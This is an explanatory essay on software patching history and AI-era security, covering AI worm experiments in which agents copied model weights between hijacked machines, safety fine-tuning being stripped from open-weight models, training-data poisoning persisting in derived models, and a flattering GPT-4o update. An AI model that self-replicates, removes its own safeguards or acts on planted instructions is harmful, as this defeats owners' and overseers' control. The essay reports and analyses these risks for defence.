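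According to Nolan's account in Fortune, Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, was unconvinced. He noted that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, that the programs had been told to spread, and that the targets required no login. Kurtzer is right that the experiment did not demonstrate what the paper's title suggests might be possible. But that the programs were told to spread is a weak objection if the concern is criminals, who would give the same instructions. The missing login is a stronger objection, although many cheap devices are badly protected.

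A large network of such boxes would also have less computing power than its size suggests. 量子位 describes a calculation based on Kimwolf, an ordinary network of hijacked devices that once included more than two million. At 15 boxes per copy, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. At the measured speed, the copies would together produce about 52,000 tokens a second. 量子位 instead gives 80,000 and equates that to 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, the number in five ordinary AI servers.

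### What limits such worms

Size is the most obvious limit. Slammer fitted into a single network message, but the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up about 54 gigabytes, or roughly 17 when compressed. At 20 megabits a second, a home connection would take six hours to upload the full file and almost two to upload the compressed one. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the security expert Watkins says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself because it needs too much computing power. Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious.

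Worms can avoid some of this. In Guan's experiments, most machines did not need a copy of the model because they could use one on another machine. In some of Air's tests, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, which might look like a normal download. But worm copies that share a model stop working if somebody finds and shuts down the machine it runs on, unless they can reach another copy of the model, and a public library can refuse suspicious downloads.

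The test networks were also easy targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, who found the exposed OpenClaw panels in January, compared many such environments to "soft jelly" in remarks quoted by Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. His argument is stronger for companies than for homes, where nobody monitors the network. But home computers have other protection, since an ordinary router blocks most incoming connections and few home computers can run a capable model. Such a worm seems more likely to start on rented servers with powerful graphics processors and careless owners.

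Watkins considers human attackers who use AI a more immediate danger than AI systems roaming the internet. That seems right for now, because someone who wants to rob a particular company can run a model on a rented server and direct it at the target, without having to work out how to move it from one victim to the next. A worm becomes attractive when the attacker wants many victims, because hijacked computers supply the computing power for each new attack. The two dangers overlap, however, since a person would probably release the worm.

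No AI-driven worm appears to have spread outside a laboratory by early December 2026. Matsuoka, who reviewed the evidence up to 5 August, lists adaptive worms only as laboratory work, and the later reports also describe experiments. Parts of such a worm have appeared separately in real attacks. In August 2025, malicious code in Nx, a popular set of programming tools, used AI agents on victims' computers to search for files worth stealing, but it did not copy itself. The following month, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript software, by using stolen logins to infect other packages. It followed a fixed method rather than using a model to plan its attacks.

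The lack of reports is weaker evidence for household devices than for company networks. A worm on a TV box could go unnoticed for months as long as the television still worked, because most owners would never check what else the box was doing.

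## How security fixes came to reach unmanaged computers

Code Red and Slammer both spread through flaws for which Microsoft had already issued patches. A patch is a change to released software that removes a flaw, and it protects a machine only after somebody installs it. On personal computers, often nobody was responsible for installing patches, and software companies did not automate installation for most home users until about 2004.

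### From the flaw to the fixed machine

First somebody has to find the flaw and report it to the software's maker, who writes and releases a patch. Then somebody responsible for each machine has to hear about the patch, install it and restart the program or the computer, because the old version keeps running in memory until then.

| Step | Administered system, about 1980 | PC, about 1990 | Home PC with automatic updates, from 2004 |
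|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Staff, users or the vendor | Owners or the vendor | Researchers, attackers or the vendor |
| Report | Staff | An owner who took the trouble | Researchers, mostly |
| Repair | Vendor | Vendor, often in the next version | Vendor |
| Release | Vendor, on mailed tapes | Vendor, on disks | Vendor, over the Internet |
| Notice | Vendor, by letter to the staff | Often no one | The PC checks for itself |
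| Installation | Systems programmers | Often no one | The PC |
| Restart | Operators, at a quiet hour | Often no one | The PC or its owner |

IBM's mainframe customers had a formal version of this process. Their staff reported faults, IBM mailed back tapes of fixes, and the customers' systems programmers tested the fixes before installing them.

The maker of a PC program could usually identify only the customers who had mailed back a registration card. In 1993 Microsoft charged $9.95 for a disk of corrections to MS-DOS 6.0, whose disk-compression feature had caused some people to lose files. Anyone with a modem could download the corrections free, but an owner who had not lost any files had little reason to look.

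This mattered less for security in 1990 because DOS had hardly any protections for a patch to repair. Patches became urgent once PCs joined a network where a stranger could exploit a flaw by sending a message.

### Updates over the network

Antivirus companies were the first to need a way to deliver updates, because every new virus made their products out of date. Around 1990 they mailed disks to subscribers every month or quarter, or posted files on bulletin boards. Later in the decade, programs such as Symantec's LiveUpdate downloaded descriptions of new viruses over the Internet.

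Microsoft launched Windows Update in 1998, along with Windows 98. The website checked which updates a PC was missing and offered to install them. Owners still had to know about the site, remember to visit it and wait for the download, often over a modem. Windows Me, released in 2000, could check for updates and download them automatically.

On 15 January 2002, after a year of damaging worm outbreaks, Bill Gates sent a memo to all Microsoft employees telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. The company then stopped most work on Windows for about two months to train its programmers and search the existing code for flaws. This improved later products but did little for the machines people already owned. The Slammer worm struck a year after the memo, and the Blaster worm seven months after that.

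In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing most patches once a month, on the second Tuesday, so that administrators could plan for them. As a result, a patch finished just after one release might wait weeks for the next.

Home users got the biggest change in August 2004 with Windows XP Service Pack 2. When a PC first started after the upgrade, a full-screen message urged the owner to turn on automatic updates. If the owner agreed, Windows downloaded and installed patches without further prompts. The service pack also turned on a firewall that blocked the uninvited connections Blaster had used. The download was around 100 megabytes and took more than four hours by modem, so Microsoft also gave the service pack away on CD.

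Automatic updating seems to have greatly increased the share of computers that were fully patched. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of 300 million Windows Update users. Ninety percent had every earlier patch, compared with fewer than 5 percent before Microsoft turned automatic updates on by default, and 80 percent received a new patch within a day. As Nappa and colleagues note, such data leave out people who have turned updating off, so the true shares were lower.

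### Worms that arrived after the patch

| Worm | Patch released | Outbreak | Days between | Share of vulnerable machines still unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 | Not known |
| Slapper | 30 July 2002 | 13 September 2002 | 45 | Almost 60% of a sample of servers |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 | Not known |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 | Not known |

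Slammer's victims, including Microsoft itself, had had six months to install the patch. Some experts quoted in New Scientist's *Slammer worm chokes the internet* thought it was too complicated to install. By the time the worm struck, Microsoft was recommending a different patch, released in October, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *SQL Slammer Hits Web Hard* (2003). Many people also didn't know they had anything to fix, because the vulnerable database was a hidden part of some other product on their machines.

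Blaster left much less time to install the patch, and far more people needed it. The earlier worms needed server software that most desktops lacked, whereas Blaster was the first to threaten every Windows desktop in its default configuration, according to Errata Security (2013). Redmond Channel Partner's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003) reports that Microsoft took the unusual step of emailing customers about the flaw. The worm's author also programmed it to flood the Windows Update site with traffic, which could have cut owners off from the patch. Microsoft avoided this by retiring the web address the worm targeted.

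Nobody knows how many PCs Blaster infected. Network sensors recorded about 106,000 addresses in the worm's busiest 24 hours, but Microsoft reported that its removal tool had cleaned 8 million computers in January 2004. The worm was still spreading that August.

Having an administrator evidently did not guarantee that a computer would be repaired promptly. The Slapper worm attacked Linux web servers through a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption package. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, tested 891 servers several times a day after the flaw became public. Only 23 percent had a fix after one week, and fewer than a third after two, although the servers' administrators had chosen to install security software and could have blocked the attack by changing one setting.

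WannaCry encrypted its victims' files and demanded payment. Most home PCs updated themselves by the time it spread in 2017, and its best-known victims were organisations. The attack disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England, although the health service had told them in March and April to install the patch. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. Microsoft had stopped supporting the older Windows XP in 2014, and no law required it to continue, but it released an emergency patch for XP once the outbreak began.

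In this case, an ordinary home PC with automatic updates was probably better protected than many professionally managed ones. Administrators can have good reasons to delay a patch. They may need to test it against hundreds of programs, or get permission from the supplier of a hospital scanner before changing its software.

### Calculating the exposure window

A machine's exposure window is the time between when a flaw can first be exploited and when that machine is fixed. The window varies between machines, so researchers often describe a population by its half-life, the time people take to fix half of the vulnerable machines. Qualys (2003), which scans its customers' networks for flaws, put the half-life of critical flaws at 30 days.

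If people fix half of the remaining machines in every half-life h, the share still open after t days is:

share still open = (1/2)^(t/h)

WannaCry appeared 59 days after the patch, so with a half-life of 30 days, the share of vulnerable machines still unpatched would have been (1/2)^(59/30), or about 26 percent. The same calculation gives 55 percent for Blaster and 1.4 percent for Slammer. But Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. If those were only 1.4 percent of the machines originally vulnerable, the total was more than five million, which seems far too many for database software reachable from the Internet. People probably patched those machines much more slowly than the formula assumes.

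The Slapper data support the same conclusion. If administrators had kept fixing vulnerable servers at the first week's rate of 23 percent, half would have been fixed in about 19 days, and only 19 percent would still have been vulnerable when the worm arrived on day 45. In fact, almost 60 percent were. Attentive administrators patch at once, and the rest may do nothing until an attack frightens them. Donelan (2004), writing to a mailing list for network operators, called this the "40/40 rule", in which about 40 percent patch before an exploit appears and another 40 percent afterwards.

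Machines can also become vulnerable again. Qualys' *The Laws of Vulnerabilities*, from February 2006, shows that the number of systems open to Slammer fell until March 2003, then jumped back to two-thirds of its earlier peak. This can happen when staff set up new machines from an old copy of the system that lacks the patch.

By 2006 Qualys was reporting half-lives of 19 days for machines that faced the Internet and 48 days for those inside a company's network, down from 21 and 62 days a year earlier. Qualys credited the improvement largely to regular patch schedules like Microsoft's, though automatic updating was also spreading.

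*The Half-life of Vulnerabilities is still 30 Days*, a 2009 post, suggests that this progress did not last. It reports that Qualys repeated its study on 2008 data and found a half-life of 29.5 days. But the 2003 figure came mostly from Internet-facing machines, and by 2006 a third of the machines Qualys scanned were internal. Weighted by that mixture, the 2006 figures average about 29 days, so the overall number could have stayed the same while both kinds of machine improved.

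Qualys found that organisations still had 63 percent of critical flaws unpatched after seven days in 2025, up from 56 percent in 2022. That is still better than the 77 percent that would remain with a 19-day half-life. But attackers have sped up more, and on average they now begin exploiting a flaw a day before its disclosure. Attacks on many flaws therefore begin before there is any patch to install.

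### Programs that Windows Update did not cover

Qualys's customers were organisations, so its figures are weak evidence about home computers. Nappa and colleagues used data from 8.4 million PCs around the world whose users ran Symantec's security software and had agreed to share information. Over five years, they followed 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs, including browsers, Adobe Reader and Flash Player.

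The researchers could also date the first known exploit for 54 of these flaws. In the median case, at most 14 percent of vulnerable PCs had the fix by then. People who install security software and agree to share data are probably more careful than average, so the figure for all PCs may have been lower.

Some versions of these programs updated silently, while others needed the user to do something. The table gives the median number of days for half of the vulnerable PCs to get a fix.

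| Program | Silent updates | Manual updates |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 20 | 26 |
| Adobe Reader | 62 | 97 |
| Flash Player | 107 | 158 |
| Average of all ten programs | 27 | 41 |

Silent updating helped, but less than the Windows Update figures might lead one to expect. The PCs of security analysts did better than either group, at 18 days, compared with 45 for all users. (Since 45 is higher than both averages in the table, these groups cannot be strictly comparable.)

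One reason for the delays was that each program had its own updater. A typical Windows user of the time had to keep up with 14 updaters, one for Windows and 13 for other software. Another reason was that PCs accumulated forgotten copies of programs. Half of the PCs in the study had Flash both in the browser and inside another Adobe product, and updating one copy did not update the other. Nappa and colleagues showed that an attacker could reach a forgotten copy even when the program the owner normally used was up to date.

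Forgotten copies also explain why two studies of Google's Chrome browser, which updates itself, got very different results. An updater that runs only when its program is open cannot fix copies that nobody opens. An earlier study of visitors to Google's websites found that 97 percent of active copies had a new version within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues, who counted every installed copy, found that it took 447 days to fix 95 percent of the vulnerable PCs.

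### What fast patching costs

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the software before and after a patch, then attack machines that don't have the patch. No public exploit for the flaw Blaster used existed when Microsoft released the fix, but Errata Security's author says his team wrote one in hours. Redmond Channel Partner reported that at least three groups had published exploits within a week, although Errata Security dates the first public one to 25 July, nine days after the patch.

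The problem is worse when two programs contain the same faulty code. Nappa and colleagues found 80 flaws shared in this way. The second program's patch came a median of 11 days after the first's, and in one case 118 days after. During that time, attackers could learn about the flaw from the first patch while users of the second program had no patch to install.

Patches can also break things. OpenSSL's repair of July 2002 introduced a new fault that let anyone crash a server by sending it invalid data. The developers corrected this on 8 August, but some people could not build the corrected version, so they released another the next day. Administrators who waited ten days avoided these problems but left their servers open to takeover in the meantime. When Windows XP Service Pack 2 came out, IBM told its employees not to install it until the company had finished testing. Dumitraș (2015), one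 of Nappa's co-authors, describes this as a conflict between closing the exposure window quickly and not breaking software that depends on the old version.

Automatic updating makes mistakes more harmful, because a single one can reach every machine before anyone notices. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Falcon ran in the most privileged part of Windows, so the fault crashed the whole computer, which crashed again whenever it restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, the update had disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The crashes disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines.

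The withdrawal did not help machines that had already crashed, because many could not stay running long enough to receive a correction. Staff had to start these one at a time in a restricted mode and delete a file by hand. Home users were largely unaffected because Falcon is a product for organisations.

The faulty file contained instructions for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the program, but not these files, which the company sent to everyone at once to protect them against new attacks. Antivirus companies had sent updates this way since the 1990s, with similar accidents. In 2010 a McAfee update wrongly flagged part of Windows XP as a virus and disabled computers around the world.

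A company can limit such failures by updating a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1 percent of the computers and stopped when they crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 percent would have waited longer for protection, but a delay of an hour or two seems well worth it unless a worm is already spreading. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after the failure.

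An update channel is also valuable to attackers. In June 2017, a month after WannaCry, attackers used the updater of a Ukrainian accounting program to distribute NotPetya, a destructive worm. It infected businesses that had installed the program's updates promptly.

### Whether finding flaws improves security

If people install patches slowly, announcing a flaw may do more harm than good. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, made this argument with a simple model. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Announcing it along with a patch leads to attacks on machines without the patch, at a cost of C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, before the flaw becomes public and the cost C_pub follows anyway. Announcing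 is therefore better only if:

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If C_pub is 100 and C_priv is 20, p has to be more than 100/120, or 83 percent. Rescorla doubted that p was anywhere near that high. If researchers were running out of flaws to find, they should find fewer over time in any given version of a program. He examined a US government database of flaws and could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant. Even on his most favourable estimate, finding half the flaws took about two and a half years.

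Rescorla recognised that the result depends heavily on how quickly people patch. If automatic updating cuts C_pub from 100 to 10 and C_priv stays at 20, announcing the flaw is worthwhile once p exceeds 10/30, or 33 percent. He recommended putting less effort into finding flaws and more into getting patches installed.

Two replies on a cryptography mailing list challenged Rescorla's assumptions about how likely others are to find the same flaw (p) and how much damage secret attacks do (C_priv). Simon (2004) wrote that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same flaws. Tödtmann (2004) pointed out that an attacker could write a worm like Slammer that exploits a secret flaw, in which case secret attacks would do far more damage than Rescorla supposed.

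Later estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered vary. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, estimate 5.7 percent a year for a collection of secret flaws. *Taking Stock* (2017), a Harvard study, puts the rate at 15 to 20 percent a year for a much larger set of flaws that researchers had reported to software makers. At 5.7 percent, a flaw has a one-in-three chance of being rediscovered within about seven years, but at 20 percent this takes only about two. So Rescorla's argument was fairly strong in 2004, when patching was slow, but automatic updates have weakened it a great deal.

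Researchers also questioned whether his data could show an improvement. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), traced flaws through seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority. Reports of flaws dating from the first version they studied declined, but slowly, and the median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age, but new code was not necessarily safer than old code. Finding flaws therefore seems to make a program more secure, provided its developers don't add new flaws as fast as they remove old ones.

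Rescorla's model leaves out the risk that a secret flaw will leak, as happened with WannaCry. The worm used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly kept to itself for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's attack code and published it in April 2017, so nobody had to rediscover the flaw. Microsoft had released the patch only a month earlier, reportedly after the agency warned it. If the agency had reported the flaw when it found it, most of the computers that WannaCry infected would probably have had the fix for years.

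## Fixing local agents and model weights after release

Automatic updates worked well for Windows because one company wrote the program, could fix it and could send the fixes to almost every copy. A local AI agent combines parts from several makers, and each part gets fixes in a different way.

| Layer | Who can change it | How a change arrives | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Its developers, or the owner if the code is open | The owner runs an update command, or an automatic updater does | Yes, by doing nothing |
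| Skills | The publisher; the library's staff can stop new downloads | The owner or the agent installs a new version, or the skill fetches new text from the publisher's website | A new version, yes; fetched text, only by removing the skill |
| Hosted model | The provider | With the owner's next request | Only by choosing another model, or an older version while the provider still offers it |
| Downloaded weights | The developer, by publishing a new file; the owner, by altering a copy | The owner downloads the new file | Yes, by doing nothing |

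The hosted model is the easiest layer to repair, since the owner has nothing to install. The harness and the downloaded weights are harder. As with a PC program in 1990, a repair doesn't reach owners who never hear about it. Repairing one layer does little for the others. A provider can train its model to resist planted instructions better, but that doesn't help if the harness leaks the owner's password.

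### OpenClaw's January fixes

On 29 January 2026, the developers renamed their project OpenClaw and released a version that fixed three serious flaws. One let an attacker take over an agent if its owner clicked a malicious link, even when the agent accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, this flaw became public on 3 February, so owners had five days to update before most attackers knew about it.

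On 9 February, SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* reported that 78 percent of exposed installations were still running outdated versions. The company inferred the version from the name on the control panel. It found 9,280 panels called Clawdbot, 9,048 called Moltbot and 5,177 called OpenClaw. These total 23,505, so the 78 percent applies to those panels, not to all 40,214 installations in the report.

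A panel's name is a fairly good clue to its version. *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (Beardslee, 2026) dates the two renamings to 27 and 29 January, so a panel with either older name almost certainly lacked the fixes. A panel with the new name could be outdated too, because the developers fixed another flaw only in the next release, on 30 January. The true share of outdated installations was therefore probably higher than 78 percent.

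These owners were about as slow as the server administrators who faced the Slapper worm in 2002, 23 percent of whom had a fix in place after a week. The comparison makes OpenClaw's owners look faster than they were, because many of the 5,177 up-to-date panels must have been new installations. SecurityScorecard noted that exposure to a flaw normally falls after the first scan as people apply patches, but here it kept rising because so many people were installing OpenClaw.

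Two searches give a rough estimate of how fast existing owners updated. Censys found 21,639 panels with the older names on 31 January, and SecurityScorecard found 18,328 about nine days later. If they covered the same installations, only 15 percent of owners had updated or disconnected in that time, which gives a half-life of about five weeks for the older panels.

To get the fixes, an owner had to run a command and restart the gateway. Someone at a university might get a notice from its security staff, but an owner at home had to learn about the fixes on their own. Beardslee reports that attackers registered lookalike web addresses within seconds of each renaming, so an owner searching for an update could have landed on an impostor's site.

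The *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* defends OpenClaw against five further accusations and finds that none of the alleged flaws was exploitable in the then-current version. However, most of the installations SecurityScorecard could see were running older versions.

### Why weights are harder to repair than programs

A programmer who finds the faulty lines in a program can usually change them and predict most of the effects. A model has no such lines to correct, because training adjusted its billions of numbers together and any one answer depends on a great many of them. Developers normally change a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of what they want. This also changes numbers that other behaviours depend on.

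Fine-tuning a model to change one behaviour can also change unrelated ones. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The researchers chose bad training data on purpose, which a typical repair would not do, but the result explains why developers have to retest the whole model after changing one part of its behaviour.

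Those tests are also less conclusive than tests of a program. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 37 percent chance of missing the problem. It takes about 3,000 conversations without misbehavior to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Attackers, however, deliberately look for the conversations in which the model misbehaves.

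Anyone who has a model's weights can also undo a fix. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusals in 13 open-weight models depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity, and that suppressing it removed the refusals with little effect on other abilities. In February 2025, Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested methods intended to remove dangerous knowledge from models and found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the best of them.

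Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to remove. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a method that withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps in their tests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues later found that small changes to the attack often defeated it. A safeguard can therefore look durable simply because its designers tried too few attacks.

In August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues reported a better result. They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, so their models never learned it. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier methods could withstand. However, the models could still use the dangerous information if a person or a search tool supplied it in the prompt. The filtering also has to be done before training, so it can't repair a model already on people's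 computers.

### Copies and derived models

Developers can't recall model weights after release. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. People had already copied the file and posted it elsewhere.

Developers have turned many copies of popular open-weight models into different models. According to Alibaba, they had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family by April 2025, for example by fine-tuning the weights for a particular task. If Alibaba corrected a fault in the original, each developer would normally have to repeat their work on the new version, and hobbyists who made a model over a weekend are unlikely to do that. Nappa and colleagues found a similar problem with faulty code shared by more than one program, though a programmer can often just swap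 in the corrected code.

Flaws in a model can persist in models derived from it. In a 2025 study, Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues planted harmful text in 0.1 percent of a model's original training data. Three of the four kinds of attack they tried still had a measurable effect after they further trained the model to be a helpful assistant.

Traits can also pass to a model trained only on another model's output. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues prompted a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model, trained on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. This worked only when both models started from the same weights, which is common in a family of derived models.

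Old models stay in use for a long time. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported on about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers that they had seen in ten months of scans. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, although the successors to Qwen2 and Gemma 2 had been available for most of that time. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was still among the most downloaded models on the Hugging Face library in 2025, but download counts are a poor measure of use compared with server scans, because automated systems fetch the same file over and over.

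Developers can handle some faults without changing the weights. The harness can refuse to run a dangerous command, or a second program can check the model's text before the agent acts on it. Antivirus programs protected flawed versions of Windows in much the same way. But these checks are part of the harness, so they reach only the owners who update it.

### Advantages of weights that don't change

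One advantage of a model that nobody can update remotely is that its developer can't accidentally make it worse after release. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became so flattering that it praised users' bad ideas. The company started to withdraw the change three days later. That August and September, three faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse for some users. Neither problem affected people running downloaded weights, just as CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 didn't affect PCs without its software.

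Weights that do not change are also easier to study. Anyone can repeat the self-copying experiments of Air and colleagues on the same Qwen files years from now, but Anthropic or OpenAI may have retired the hosted models by then. A company that has tested a file thoroughly also knows it will be the same next month.

Companies and researchers benefit from this more than home users, who rarely test a model before relying on it. It also helps attackers, who can practise against their own copy of the weights with no provider watching. An attack that works will keep working on every agent that uses the same file.

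### How AI changes the exposure window

AI also affects how quickly attackers exploit flaws in ordinary software. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 30 days, about 93 percent are still vulnerable to an attack that starts three days after the patch is released, compared with 55 percent for Blaster.

Some attacks are nearly that fast. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a flaw that an AI agent discovered in the remote-access software BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within seven. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study patches and attack machines that lack them, rather than to find new flaws.

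The typical delay is much longer but has shrunk. According to figures from the security company VulnCheck, cited in Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. If the share of unpatched machines halves every 30 days, 6 percent would still be vulnerable after 120 days and 16 percent after 80. But VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that, of the flaws first attacked in 2025, 29 percent were attacked on or before the day they were published.

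In October 2025 the security specialists Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch. This is about right for the few flaws that attackers exploit, but it overstates the danger from the rest. Since June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA has required federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check whether an intruder has already got in, but nobody sets such a deadline for home computers.

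### The surge in recorded flaws

VulnCheck counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws by 13 November 2026, according to Cornelißen, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In September, experts had projected 96,000 for the full year. Krebs on Security reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume.

AI is probably the main cause of the surge but not the only one. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to organisations clearing old backlogs and to open-source projects getting sustained scrutiny for the first time.

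Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of these flaws, or 1,363 so far in 2026, according to VulnCheck, which considers the share stable. But a stable share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws. The share also depends on how people count. CIO Dive gave VulnCheck's figure for 2025 as less than 1 percent. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, counts them separately from the total because more organisations can now issue official flaw numbers, which raises the total without any change in attacks.

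Evidence on whether the surge has led to more attacks is mixed. The Next Web reports that, in VulnCheck's half-year figures, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, barely more than the 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Google keeps a much shorter list of exploited flaws, which Greig reports grew by 141 between January and August 2026, already more than the 127 added in all of 2025.

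When more flaws appear each month, owners have to patch faster to stay equally safe, even if attackers exploit the same share of them. The average number of unpatched flaws on a machine is the number that appear each month multiplied by the months each one stays unpatched. If two serious flaws a month affect a PC's programs and each stays unpatched for a month, the PC has two unpatched flaws on average. If four appear a month, the owner has to patch them in half the time to keep the average at two.

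### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI has sped up the finding of flaws more than the fixing. Since April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used Claude models to search important software for flaws. The company publishes running totals for open-source software and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
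|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws reported to them, or about 12 percent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists only 217 fixes, and 4,866 further flaws reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed", while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number seems the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about flaws and ends its review with an advertisement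 for its products.

In VulnCheck's harshest comparison, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. But most of the findings were candidates that no maintainer had heard about yet, and maintainers had less than two months to deal with the rest.

Too few people are available to check the findings. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The company began offering maintainers a scanner whose results they check themselves, which moves the work to people who are often volunteers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, examined 34 reports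 from Anthropic, of which 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

The delay matters more if attackers can find the same flaws with similar models. The chance that somebody else finds a flaw, which Rescorla calls p, is rising. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger went from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding these flaws during the delay. Some of the duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice. In at least one clear case of rediscovery, according to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

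### Whether home computers benefit

AI can fix software flaws as well as find them. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, seven teams' AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and wrote working patches for 43 of them. According to APNIC, Mozilla's developers have used AI to find and fix hundreds of problems in a single release of their software.

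A home PC with automatic updates gets these benefits with no effort from its owner. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, objects to judging an update by the number of flaws it fixes, because some flaws are easier to exploit than others. This matters to a company deciding what to patch first, but a home user can ignore it because one restart installs all the fixes, however many there are.

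Machines that don't update themselves may end up worse off, because AI can help attackers work out a flaw from its patch. If maintainers release twice as many patches, attackers learn of twice as many ways in, while a neglected router, an old TV box or a forgotten copy of OpenClaw stays unprotected. Anthropic warns that a flaw it lists as patched may still be open on many machines.

A local agent could in principle check every program for updates and install them, which people often neglect to do at home. OpenClaw already has a command that looks for unsafe settings and corrects them, but the owner has to know about it and run it. Schneier, Adkins and Evron imagine organisations using AI to write their own patches for other companies' software, which raises the question of who would be liable if a patch broke something.

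There seems to be no good evidence yet on how well agents maintain home computers. An agent allowed to replace any program on a machine would also be a tempting target, since an instruction planted in an email or web page might cause it to install an attacker's software as an update. For most owners, an updater that accepts only files its developer has digitally signed looks safer, because such instructions cannot make it install anything else.

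## Who detects an attack and organises the response

Incident response is the organised work of detecting, analysing, containing and repairing a security breach. In the 1970s, one shift of operators could do all of this on a central computer. If a program ran out of control, they stopped it, checked the log to see whose account had started it and restored any damaged files from tape.

Networks made this harder because the source of the trouble could now be a computer in another state, run by people whose phone number nobody had.

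### The Morris worm

In 1988 the Internet linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, companies and government laboratories. Each site looked after its own machines, and nobody managed the whole network. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that attacked two common kinds of computer running Unix. According to *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of incident response (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), he had intended a harmless experiment. A jury later convicted him. The worm destroyed no data, but a faulty check let it infect the same machine repeatedly, until the copies left little computing power for anything else.

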